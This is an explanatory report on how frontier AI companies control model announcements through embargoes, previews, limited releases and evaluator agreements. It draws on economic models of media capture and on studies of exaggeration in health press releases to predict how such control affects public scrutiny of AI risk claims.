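# How controlled announcements shape what the public learns about frontier AI risk

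## How an AI announcement is controlled

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. When one of these companies has a new model, its staff know the model first and decide which officials, testers, customers and reporters see it early, and on what terms. Most of what they tell these people is about what the model can do, including what harm it could do. Legislators and investors act on these capability claims, often before anyone outside the company has had much chance to check them.

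Film studios and scientific journals control their announcements in much the same way. It is unclear whether such control leaves claims about AI less well checked, because a reporter who gets material early also gets more time to check it.

### The terms of access

Companies and journalists use several arrangements, which differ mainly in what the recipient gives up. In the table, "outside comment" means an assessment by someone who had no part in the work and has no stake in it.

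| Arrangement | What happens | What the recipient may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | A journalist gets information early and agrees to wait | Publish before a set time |
| Close-hold embargo | The same, with a condition about sources | Publish, or seek outside comment, before the set time |
| Exclusive | One outlet alone gets early information or an interview | Often nothing; rival outlets simply go without |
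| Preview | People the company has chosen use an unreleased model | Usually, discuss the model before launch |
| Limited release | The company announces a model to everyone, but only selected customers or partners can use it | Whatever the contract rules out; everyone else may not use the model at all |
| Information subsidy | A company supplies ready-made material, such as a press release or demonstration, that makes a story cheaper to produce | Nothing |
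| Sponsored commentary | Someone comments whom an interested party pays, employs or otherwise rewards | Often nothing explicit, though criticism may cost the next invitation |

An ordinary embargo restricts only when reporters can publish. In *What is research journal embargo?*, Cutts (2026) advises new science writers that they may show an embargoed paper to an outside source if that person also keeps it confidential. Restricting the timing can still hurt the audience. Reason magazine mentions video game critics who got a game early but could not publish their reviews until 12 hours after it went on sale. A close-hold embargo also prevents reporters from consulting outside sources before it lifts. In 2011, a press officer at the US Food and Drug Administration told reporters they could not call around for comment until the embargo lifted, according to Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates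 the Media*.

Organisations other than companies also use these tools. More than two dozen groups from left and right wanted the White House to publish its AI security framework in September 2026. Gold (2026) disclosed in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that they gave their letter to a single outlet first. An information subsidy works without any agreement because reporters are short of time. In *Mind the hack*, Cartwright cites an estimate by the journalist Nick Davies that only 20% of stories in quality British newspapers were produced without help from press releases or wire services.

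Science reporters were the ones who asked for embargoes. In the 1920s, Cartwright recounts, the science editors of newspapers and news agencies began to demand advance copies of papers so that they could get difficult material right, and by the 1950s most elite journals were sending copies out under embargo. A second restriction dates from 1969, when Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, declared that the journal would refuse work already published elsewhere. *More on the Ingelfinger rule*, a later editorial in the journal, describes this rule as an understanding with authors and the embargo as an agreement with the media. Relman (1981), in *The ingelfinger rule*, wrote that the rule was meant to discourage the spread of research reports in the popular media before the journal published them. The wording for authors, reproduced in the *Health Journalism Glossary*,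 exempted news reports of formal public talks at scientific meetings. The rule can lead even a reporter who has signed nothing to make mistakes. In 2000 David Whitehouse of the BBC heard early about signs of water on Mars but could not check the details with the scientists. He wrote that water appeared to be seeping out, when the pictures showed only the remains of old springs.

### One launch, in time order

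The sequence below is a composite, drawn mostly from what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 and 2026. A given launch may not include every step.

Government officials are often the first outsiders to hear of a model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework for vetting the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Later that month, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government before announcing its GPT-5.6 models. At this stage the company and a few officials know what the model can do, and neither tells the public. The company can cite the resulting clearance at launch. It also has some choice over who examines the model. In September 2026 Anthropic declined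 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Official examiners are not necessarily detached, either. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described staff at the supposedly independent US centre, CAISSI, reporting informally to a White House office.

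Independent evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its risk evidence, may start work around the same time. They can learn a great deal, but their contracts govern what they may publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking significant control over publication. The companies reasonably feared for their trade secrets, but another person with knowledge of past dealings pointed out that what a company considers a secret can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk.

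Both companies qualified this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

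The company then invites developers, writers or business customers to preview the model under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep quiet about what they see. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, signed one before OpenAI filmed him trying GPT-5. The guests learn how the model behaves over a few hours of use, but they cannot discuss it until launch. At launch, these guests, whom the company chose, are almost the only outsiders who can speak about the model from experience.

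Reporters may receive the announcement under embargo, but the terms are private, so outsiders can seldom tell how often AI companies do this. Everything-PR's *Ship Cadence Is the New Marketing* argues that AI companies have replaced the timed press embargo with a continuous stream of releases. This is the opinion of one public relations trade site, and companies still release large models on a set day with prepared statements. Under an embargo, the reporter has the company's claims and figures but cannot publish them until an agreed time. The usual terms allow the reporter to consult an expert, but the expert must then judge a model that he or she has probably never used. The finished stories appear at the time the company chose and are based largely on its own material.

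At that hour everyone may speak, and many outlets speak at once. A writer for the American Geophysical Union, which publishes journals without embargoes and so has an interest in the matter, described the mechanism in Physics Today: editors know that competitors will run the embargoed story, expect to look foolish without it, and conclude that it must be the week's most important science news. This is pack journalism, many outlets running the same story at the same time because they expect rivals to run it. Launch-day stories also carry the company's own phrases. On 3 September 2026 International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) put OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" in its headline. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)

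The company's post appears at the same moment, often with a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anyone can now read the figures, but the company has chosen the tests and the comparisons. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* critiques OpenAI's 2024 post on GPT-4o, which reported that the model scored 88.7% on a widely used multiple-choice exam. OpenAI had let GPT-4o reason step by step before answering, while the rival models in the comparison had not done so. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but omitted that the other models had been tested without it.

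Sponsored posts reach people who will never read a system card. The creators who make them know roughly what their host has shown them, and in principle they may speak freely. According to Marketing-Interactive, after OpenAI took a group of online creators on a trip, one defended the trip by saying she would always take a chance to be in the room with the people steering such a change. By her account, the reward was access, which a company can withhold next time. Other creators attacked the trip, so the audience at least learned of the connection between OpenAI and the creators.

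The public gets access last, and the first tests that the company does not arrange begin only then. Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch* (2026) describes the usual sequence: a company announces the model, opens it to developers or subscribers, and widens access as demand grows. Outside testing can then be quick. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) reports that GPT-5 drew mixed reviews within 24 hours of its release. Under a limited release, such testing may hardly begin. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the government had approved roughly 20 customers, and OpenAI had named none of them. Promised launch dates are also unreliable. Everything-PR's *AI Launch Dates Tested* (2026) followed 30 launches for 90 days and found dated records to back the promise in 16, though a missing record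 does not prove a missed date.

### What narrower scrutiny would mean

"Less scrutiny" is too vague to test, but four quantities come close to what critics of embargoes mean by it, and a researcher can count each in a set of news stories.

One measure is outside comment, the share of stories that quote at least one person with no part in the work and no stake in it. Another is caveats, the share of stories that mention a known limit of the evidence. A story that reported GPT-4o's 88.7% but left out the difference in method would lack one. Repeated errors can be measured by counting the stories that copy a mistake or misleading comparison from the original material. Chan gives a possible example: Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with scores from the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and many people concluded that Opus was well ahead of the GPT-4 version available when Opus was released, although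 that version scored higher than Opus on more than half of the tests both had taken. The last measure is the speed of correction, the time between the first stories and corrections by the same outlets.

If 40% of embargoed stories contained outside comment, that figure would mean little unless we also knew the share for similar stories that broke without an embargo. An ordinary embargo could well raise the share, since it gives a reporter days to find an expert, while one rushing to publish without an embargo may have an hour. A close-hold embargo can only lower the share at the moment of publication. These counts also don't measure the quality of the comment, and five experts who have not used a model may tell the reader less than one who has.

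### Playing risk down and playing it up

Weak scrutiny lets errors through in either direction, and a company can gain from both.

AI companies gain from playing down risk because a model that looks safe is easier to sell and harder to restrict. Chan's main example is OpenAI's test of whether GPT-4 could help people design biological weapons. OpenAI split the task into five stages, from first ideas to release of the agent, and tested experts and students. Access to the model improved the students' results at three stages and the experts' at all five. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate hypotheses. Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely, so statisticians require stronger evidence from each. With the usual 5% threshold, each of five tests would have to reach 1%. By that standard, OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect. Chan objects that the stages make up one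 task and that the combined improvement was significant. The correction is standard, and OpenAI may have chosen it in good faith, but a reporter working from the headline result would have reassured readers in a way the combined data did not support.

The case for suspecting exaggeration is less direct. Critics in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* say that talk of catastrophe exaggerates the technology's potential, lifts share prices and draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Separately, David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, argues that alarm about models anyone can download could lead to rules that entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The timing of the warnings can also look bad. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026) notes that in one fortnight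 of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a call for a global slowdown, released a new flagship model and filed to sell shares to the public.

The warnings may still be true. Sacks blamed Amodei for alarming Washington about Claude Mythos, a model skilled at finding software flaws, but conceded that "there was some truth to it". Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. Officials grew more concerned after the Mythos warning, and in June 2026 Anthropic had to take two new models offline within days of unveiling them. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* describes the commercial trade-off as early influence in exchange for earlier accountability. Amodei, quoted in Willison (2026), denies that warnings by AI leaders are the main reason the public dislikes AI, and blames a distrust of companies and governments that goes back decades. His reply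 addresses the effect of the warnings but not the motive for them.

A single announcement can make a model seem both more and less dangerous. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as a "step change in capabilities" but also said it was below the company's own risk threshold. Checking only whether coverage was too favourable would capture just one of these effects, so it matters whether an uncorrected claim overstates or understates the danger.

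### Why the evidence comes from other fields

Researchers have few AI launches to study, and the terms of access are mostly secret. Science and business news offer far more material. Researchers can compare a press release and the resulting stories against the original journal paper, and they can use advertising records to check whether an outlet covers its advertisers more gently.

Embargoed science news is an imperfect comparison for AI announcements. Other specialists have normally peer reviewed an embargoed journal paper before publication, whereas a company can post claims about its model without any such review. The company also sells the model it is describing. Journals and universities want publicity too, but they do not usually sell what they announce. These differences suggest that AI announcements are less reliable to begin with, so a reporter who merely repeats them does more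 harm.

Once a chatbot is on general sale, thousands of people outside the company can try to break it the same afternoon, much sooner than most laboratory results are checked. They can't test models that the company keeps internal. In November 2026, The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. A reporter covering a story like this has only the employees' word, whereas a science reporter under even the strictest embargo can usually read the paper.

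## What economic theory predicts about embargoes, access and advertising

An embargo gives a reporter time to check a capability claim but no particular reason to do so. Economists study problems like this with simple models. They write down what each party gains from each choice, then work out what a self-interested party would do. The payoffs in the worked examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI news.

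### The race to publish

Suppose two outlets receive the same announcement at the same time. Each can publish a story immediately or spend a few hours checking it first. The outlet that publishes first gains 10 in readers and prestige, and the other gains 2. If they tie, each gains 6. Checking a story adds 3, because readers come to trust the outlet. Assume for now that the only drawback of checking is the delay.

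| One outlet's payoff | Its rival rushes | Its rival checks |
|---|---|---|
| It rushes | 6 | 10 |
| It checks | 2 + 3 = 5 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

An outlet scores one point more by rushing than by checking, whatever its rival does. Both outlets therefore rush and get 6 points each, although they would have got 9 each if both had checked. An ordinary embargo solves this problem because both outlets publish at the agreed hour, whether or not they checked the story. They always tie, and a tie is worth 6 points to an outlet with an unchecked story and 9 to an outlet with a checked one.

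Checking also takes work, since the reporter has to find an expert, explain the material and wait for an answer. Suppose this work subtracts 4 from the outlet's payoff. Under the embargo a checked story now brings 6 + 3 − 4 = 5 and an unchecked one 6, so both outlets skip the check even though they have days to do it. If a longer embargo made experts easier to reach, so that the work subtracted only 2, a checked story would bring 7 and both would check again. An embargo therefore gives outlets time to check but doesn't ensure that they will. Each outlet weighs the work only against its own gain of 3. A legislator who acts on a false claim may lose far more, but the legislator does not pay the outlet to prevent the mistake.

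A close-hold embargo, which bars reporters from seeking outside comment until it lifts, brings back the race to publish. Suppose the extra 3 comes entirely from outside comment. When the embargo lifts, each outlet must publish what it has or hold the story while it calls someone, so the payoffs are again those in the table, even if the call costs nothing. An outlet that waits while its rival publishes gets 5 instead of 6. Reporters still have days to read the company's material, which is useful when there is a full system card, but until then nobody outside the company can point out what the material omits.

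*Competition and Errors in Breaking News* (Shahanaghi, 2022) develops a fuller version, in which outlets look for a source to confirm a story but can publish without one. Outlets that fear being beaten publish more unconfirmed stories. Once one outlet has published, its rivals grow more confident that the story is true and may repeat it immediately without confirming it, so a single error can spread. An embargo should reduce both problems, since no outlet can publish first or copy a rival's story. But the paper also shows that an outlet with no competitors will publish unconfirmed stories if mistakes do it little harm afterwards. Mistakes in launch coverage probably do an outlet little harm, because a story that attributes a false claim to the company is still accurate about what the company said.

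Competition can also encourage checking. *The newsroom dilemma* (Pant and Trombetta, 2025) models two outlets that want to be first but also want a reputation for research. Readers see which outlet published first, but not how much research went into either story. An outlet that publishes second and turns out to be right therefore shows that it did the research, which an outlet without a rival can't show in this way. Two competing outlets may research more than either would alone when a scoop is worth little, but they research less when it is worth a lot.

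Pant and Trombetta do not discuss embargoes, but their equations allow a guess. In their model, an outlet without rivals does the research if the cost is no more than

(1 − π) × (γ(R) − γ(W)).

Here π is the chance that the outlet's first information is already right, γ(R) is its reputation after a story that proves right, and γ(W) is its reputation after one that proves wrong. Under an embargo, a careful outlet cannot distinguish itself by publishing second, but it does not risk losing the scoop either. Each outlet then faces the same condition as an outlet without rivals. If that reasoning holds, embargoes should increase research on stories that every outlet wants to break, such as the launch of a flagship model, and may reduce it on slower ones. The model leaves out one point in favour of embargoes, which is that readers can compare stories and see which reporters consulted an outside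 expert.

The formula also suggests how an information subsidy could discourage checking. Suppose being right rather than wrong adds 0.5 to an outlet's reputation. If the first information is right 60% of the time, research is worth up to 0.2 to the outlet. If it is right 90% of the time, research is worth only up to 0.05. Accurate press material may therefore lead to less reporting, and a press release that only looks reliable could have the same effect.

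Pant and Trombetta also consider a source who wants a story published quickly, without further research. If a scoop is worth a lot, the source should tell both outlets and let them race. If it is worth little, and the outlets have little interest in research for its own sake, the source may do better to give one outlet an exclusive, because two outlets might each delay publishing to show how careful they are.

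Even manipulated announcements can inform people once journalists cover them. In the model presented in *A theory of financial media*, press coverage leads companies to manipulate their announcements more, yet share prices become more informative on average. Traders in that model learn of the announcements only through the press, so without coverage they would not hear of them at all.

### Access as a repeated exchange

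An embargo holds only if outlets lose something by breaking it. In the example with free checking, an outlet that checked its story and then published an hour early would get 10 + 3 = 13 instead of 9. It waits because the company would otherwise exclude it from the next briefing. The same threat can discourage outlets from criticizing the company.

Let b be what a reporter gains, once, from publishing a critical story instead of a gentle one. Let a be the value of access at each later launch, such as a briefing, a preview or an interview, and suppose that the company never readmits a critic. Later benefits count for less than immediate ones, so the reporter multiplies by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, for each launch that passes. The factor also reflects the chance that the reporter will have moved to another subject by then. Future access is worth

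a·d + a·d² + a·d³ + … = a·d/(1 − d),

and the reporter softens the story if this sum exceeds b. Softening here means leaving the company's account unchallenged, whether that account plays the danger down or up.

If a = 1, d = 0.8 and b = 3, future access is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4, which is more than 3, so the reporter softens the story. If anyone can test the product on release day, early access still saves time but is worth less, say a = 0.5. The value of future access then falls to 2, and the reporter publishes the criticism. With these values of d and b, the reporter's choice changes at a = 0.75. A limited release makes early access worth more, because a reporter whom the company shuts out may have no other way to try the model.

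Frequent launches could give the company more influence over the reporter. If AI companies release products in a continuous stream, as Everything-PR argued, the next invitation comes soon and d may be closer to 1. At d = 0.9, access worth only 0.5 per launch adds up to 4.5, and the reporter softens the story again. But each invitation may be worth less when there are so many.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the ban is permanent. If the company excluded a critic from just one launch, the original reporter would lose only 0.8 and would publish. Companies also want coverage, so shutting out a widely read outlet hurts them as well as the outlet. Still, a reporter who doesn't know the company's policy will be cautious if they think a long exclusion is likely.

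Reporters can trade favourable coverage for access only while readers believe them. In Eraslan and Özertürk's *Information Gatekeeping, Access Control and Media Bias* (2016), a politician decides whether to admit a journalist who may be honest, corrupt or strategic. Favourable coverage helps the politician only if voters believe it, so he wants a journalist whom the public trusts but who will bury bad news. In this model, a strategic journalist can appear trustworthy to the public and compliant to the politician when weak politicians are common, the public starts with enough trust in journalists, there is enough suspicion that some are corrupt, and the public can learn little from other sources. Public testing on release day gives readers another source, which reduces the value of soft coverage to the company and of access to the reporter.

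Reporters sometimes "trade off a present good for a future good", in the words of a source in Editor & Publisher's *Access denied or granted*, because they may need the same people later. There is also some evidence of this in business news. Xu's *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks* examined newspaper articles about mergers and takeovers from 1997 to 2016 and found that journalists with ties to the buying company's management used significantly fewer negative words about it and were more likely to quote its executives. The ties included shared schools and social media connections, so friendship may account for part of the difference.

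### Buying silence from many outlets

A lenient story from one reporter does little for a company if another outlet publishes the damaging fact. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models how much it costs a government to stop every outlet from publishing. In the model, n identical outlets may obtain proof that the politician in office is bad, and he can offer each of them money or a favour to suppress it.

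An outlet earns revenue A from its audience if it alone publishes the story (Besley and Prat call this a). If several outlets publish, they share A equally. Legal limits and the risk of prosecution make favours awkward to deliver, so a favour worth 1 to an outlet costs the politician τ. Staying in office is worth r to him.

One might expect each outlet to settle for the share it gives up, A/n. But if all the others keep quiet, an outlet that refuses has the story to itself and earns the whole of A. The politician must therefore pay every outlet as if it were the only one with the news. His total bill is nτA, and he can silence the press only if

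n ≤ r/(τA).

If A = 10, τ = 2 and r = 100, silencing each outlet costs him 20, so he can afford to silence five. Silencing six would cost 120, which is more than r, so he would pay none of them and the news would come out. If each outlet accepted only its share, the total would be 20 regardless of the number of outlets.

In this model, the press is better protected when there are many independent outlets, the story has a large audience, and passing favours is costly. Besley and Prat illustrate how expensive silence can be with the case of Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief in Peru, who kept records of his bribes and whose payments to the media were about a hundred times larger than those to judges and politicians. They also compare 88 countries and find that national leaders had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where a few newspapers dominated the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere.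 They acknowledge that this comparison does not establish cause.

A politician can offer outlets exclusive interviews instead of bribes to keep them quiet. Besley and Prat assume that the politician gives up nothing by granting interviews, but that each interview is worth less as more outlets get one. Suppose an interview is worth 30 divided by the number of outlets that receive it, and A is still 10. With two outlets, each interview is worth 15, more than A, so both keep quiet. With four, each is worth 7.5, less than A, so each outlet would rather publish the damaging story. More outlets again make silence harder to obtain, here because each interview is worth less.

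Applying any of this to AI companies is an inference. For a company, r would be what it gains from keeping a fact out of the news, perhaps in sales or lighter regulation. But a company cannot offer outlets everything a government can, and its rivals, former employees and outside researchers can publish a damaging fact without a news outlet. Besley and Prat also assume that outlets cannot invent news, so in their model the politician can hide proof but cannot spread an exaggeration.

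Counting all the outlets that cover AI would also be too reassuring. In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, and the politician needs to pay only those whose reporting was good enough to find the proof. For AI, the relevant number is probably how many outlets can assess a model or find someone who can. Under a limited release, that number could be very small, even if hundreds of outlets report the launch.

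More outlets may not always make the press harder to silence. Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020), in *The Price of Silence*, drop the assumption that one published story informs every voter. A politician buying silence can then leave some small outlets alone and pay the rest. Competition also makes each outlet less profitable, and so cheaper to buy. Suppose profit rises with the square of readership. If the number of outlets doubles and each has half as many readers, the price of each outlet's silence falls, very roughly, to a quarter. The politician has twice as many to pay, so the total bill halves. Under such conditions, a press with a moderate number of outlets may be freer than one with very few or very many.

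Groups with opposed interests may also compete to influence the same press. AI companies and investors disagree about regulation, for instance, and each side has reasons to court reporters. In *Competitive Media Capture*, Alonso and Padró i Miquel (2022) model two lobbies that push news channels in opposite directions. In their model, coverage becomes more polarised, but viewers discount extreme reports.

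### Advertisers

*What Do the Papers Sell* (Ellman and Germano, 2006) models newspapers that sell news to readers and space to advertisers, who pay openly. Readers value accuracy, but accurate news may reduce advertisers' sales. A tobacco company, for example, does not benefit from accurate reporting on smoking.

The model's running example measures accuracy from 0 to 1. A newspaper without competitors reports with full accuracy while advertising is unimportant. It cuts accuracy to about 0.43 once the number of advertisers passes 0.97 (the units have meaning only within the model). Once the number passes 4, it cuts accuracy to 0.375, the lowest level that keeps all its readers.

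Adding a second newspaper reverses the result. Past 0.97, both papers report with full accuracy and charge readers nothing, because each reader brings in so much advertising revenue that neither paper will risk losing readers to a more accurate rival. More advertising therefore makes reporting more accurate, even though advertisers want it to be less accurate. This holds only if papers cannot pay people to read them. If they can, for example by including valuable coupons, they compete on price instead and accuracy drops to zero.

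If advertisers commit in advance to leaving any paper that reports too accurately, both papers give in, and accuracy is back at 0.375 once advertising reaches 1.54. Ellman and Germano quote a letter in which the carmaker Chrysler told publications to alert it in advance to any editorial content that might seem "provocative or offensive". They also describe how the Spanish electricity company Endesa began paying for a costly supplement in the newspaper La Vanguardia after a run of critical stories. Observers called the payment a hidden subsidy that Endesa would withdraw if the criticism continued.

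Ellman and Germano extend the result to anyone who can withdraw a large part of a newspaper's revenue. This would include an AI company that bought advertising from a publisher or licensed its archive only if the payments made up a large part of that publisher's revenue. Trombetta and Rossignoli note that researchers have since measured gentler coverage of car recalls when the manufacturer was an advertiser.

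### Predictions to test

The models yield predictions about outside comment, caveats, repeated errors and the speed of correction. All of them compare stories of similar importance.

- Stories under an ordinary embargo should contain more outside comment than stories without one, above all when every outlet wants to be first. This prediction favours embargoes, and it fails if the two shares are equal.
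- Embargoes should also reduce the mistakes that reporters make in haste or copy from one another. Mistakes in the company's own material should survive if checking is expensive, and then appear in many outlets at the same hour.
- Longer notice should bring more outside comment, because it makes experts easier to reach. It should help less when the experts cannot use the model.
- Under a close-hold embargo, the first stories should contain almost no outside comment. Experts should appear in later stories, and corrections should come later than under an ordinary embargo.
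- Reporters who depend on a company for access should challenge its claims less often than other reporters do. The difference should shrink when the public can test the product on release day and grow under a limited release. A reporter who is about to leave the subject should become more critical.
- An exclusive on a story that is not urgent should show less checking than the same material given to several outlets. For an urgent story without an embargo, the exclusive may show more, since its recipient does not have to race.
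- Damaging facts should come out sooner when more outlets can establish them independently. Competition in a laboratory setting did improve accuracy: in the experiment reported in *Reducing Misinformation* (2023), media firms spent significantly more on it when readers used several sources. A large number of poor outlets may not have the same effect.
- Outlets should treat an advertiser most gently when they have no local competitor, or when the advertiser provides much of their revenue and can credibly threaten to leave. Where neither is true, competition for readers should keep coverage accurate.

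## Press releases and the news they produce: comparisons and a randomised trial

If announcements are hard to check, their mistakes should reappear in the news. Health research is a good place to look for this, because each finding produces a scientific paper, a press release, and news stories. Researchers can compare the three to see where an exaggeration first appears.

### From paper to press release to story

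In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the papers behind them and with any resulting stories in the national press, 668 in all. They looked for advice to readers that went further than the paper's, claims of cause drawn from correlations alone, and conclusions about humans drawn from animals, cells or simulations.

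For causal claims, the coders rated every text on a seven-point scale. Saying that wine "is associated with" cancer scores lower than saying it "might increase" the risk, and "can increase" scores higher still. "Increases" scores highest. In releases and stories, the coders rated the headline and the first two sentences, where news writers put the main claim. In papers, they rated the abstract and the discussion. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it scored higher than the paper. Coding one set of texts took three to four hours. Two people independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed on 91% of it.

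By this measure, 40% of the releases contained exaggerated advice, 33% exaggerated causal claims and 36% exaggerated relevance to humans. Each percentage covers only the releases in which that kind of exaggeration could occur.

The stories largely followed the releases. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did so too, compared with 18% when it did not. The odds of exaggeration were therefore 0.81/0.19 = 4.26 after an exaggerated release and 0.18/0.82 = 0.22 after any other, which gives an odds ratio of about 19.4. The published figure is 19.7, which Sumner and colleagues round to 20; the small difference comes from rounding the percentages. Exaggeration was about four and a half times as common in stories that followed an exaggerated release, not 20 times, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence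 interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) of 7.6 to 51, partly because only 34 of the releases with exaggerated causal claims received any coverage.

The pattern was stronger for conclusions about humans (86% of stories against 10%) and weaker for advice (58% against 17%).

Two later studies repeated the comparison. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from eight journals, including Nature, Science and The Lancet. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) returned to the original 20 universities for the first halves of 2014 and 2015, and this time two people coded every text. The table gives the results for causal claims.

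| Study | Source of the releases | Stories exaggerated after an exaggerated release | Stories exaggerated after other releases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues, 2014 | 20 universities, 2011 | 81% | 18% | 19.7 |
| Sumner and colleagues, 2016 | 8 journals, 2011 | 80% | 26% | 10.9 |
| Bratton and colleagues, 2019 | The same universities, 2014–15 | 82% | 16% | 23.7 |

Exaggeration was less common in the journals' releases, 21% of which overstated a causal claim, compared with 33% of the universities'. Authors usually have less say over a journal's release than over their own university's, so this difference doesn't fit many scientists' assumption that authors restrain press officers. The 2016 study suggests that universities exaggerate more because they compete harder with one another for attention.

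The result for advice did not replicate. In Bratton and colleagues' sample, news stories exaggerated advice in 49% of cases when the press release had done so and in 60% when it had not, a difference that chance could easily produce. They suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice explains the result. If a paper links chocolate to less disease and a press officer adds a warning not to eat too much, the warning counts as exaggerated advice.

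All three studies take the paper as the standard, but the paper may itself exaggerate. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, followed 41 clinical trials from the abstract through the release to a news item. They looked for spin, wording that emphasises a treatment's benefit, for example by focusing on a favourable subgroup when the main result was not significant. Seventeen abstracts contained spin, and in 16 of those cases the same spin appeared in both the release and the news item. Of the 24 abstracts without spin, only three led to a release that had it. The two reviewers agreed only moderately on what counted as spin, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, a method that treats the abstract as correct would miss most of the spin they found. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal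 overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, estimated that 40% of the 168 correlational papers they collected also overstated causal claims.

### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

There is only weak evidence that bolder claims in press releases attract more reporters. In the 2014 study, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one story, compared with 50% of the others. The figures were 66% and 49% for journal releases, and 57% and 56% in the replication. None of these differences is statistically significant.

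These results all point the same way, though. In the first two studies combined, 57 of 95 exaggerated releases got coverage (60%), compared with 124 of 251 others (49%). This is a crude sum of raw counts, and for advice the journals' results went the other way, with exaggerated releases getting less coverage (34% against 53%). A Dutch study of 129 university releases by Schat and colleagues, which Bratton and colleagues describe, found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Exaggeration may therefore still increase coverage modestly. Press officers may also exaggerate most when a study is dull, which would hide a real increase.

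Bratton and colleagues also describe an experiment, which avoids that problem. Trainee journalists judged the newsworthiness of press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect which stories they chose. When asked for their reasons, the trainees mostly mentioned the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

### The randomised trial

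The close match between releases and stories does not prove that one causes the other. With some papers, the press officer and the reporter may make the same mistake independently. To find out, researchers have to change the releases and see whether the news changes.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, did so with nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders. The offices sent in draft releases shortly before issuing them, and the researchers assigned each of 312 drafts at random to one of four conditions:

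- For 89 releases, the control group, they suggested only a harmless change of word, such as "drink" for "beverage".
- For 64, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence. A correlational study should get "may increase" or "is linked to", while an experiment could keep "increases".
- For 79, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could establish cause.
- For 80, they suggested both changes.

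The press offices could accept, edit or reject each suggestion. Two coders who did not know the condition then analysed the 2,257 resulting news items.

Adams and colleagues analysed the results in two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as they were assigned, whether or not the press office followed the suggestions. Because the assignment was random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference in the news can be attributed to the suggestions. An as-treated analysis groups the releases by what they finally contained. This is closer to the question of interest, since reporters see only the final text, but these groups were not randomised and may differ in other ways.

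| Share of news items containing | Intention-to-treat: change suggested / not suggested | As-treated: present in final release / absent |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matches the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| A main claim that matches the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| A statement about whether the study shows cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

Of the three intention-to-treat differences, only the one for headlines is statistically significant. But the improvement came from the group that received both suggestions, where 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group. In the group that received only the suggestion about headlines and claims, 49% did. The researchers had not recruited enough releases to compare the four groups reliably.

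The randomised comparison showed a small effect because the suggestions changed few releases. The two groups meant to receive better-matched claims contained 144 releases. In 55 of them the claims already matched the evidence, and another 30 made no causal claim. Press offices rejected the suggestion for 24 more. The main claim changed in the remaining 35, and the headline changed in only nine. In the final releases, 76% of headlines matched the evidence where the researchers had intended to intervene, compared with 70% where they had not. For main claims the figures were 91% and 82%. The press offices that joined the trial seem to have become more careful before it began, or because they knew someone was watching.

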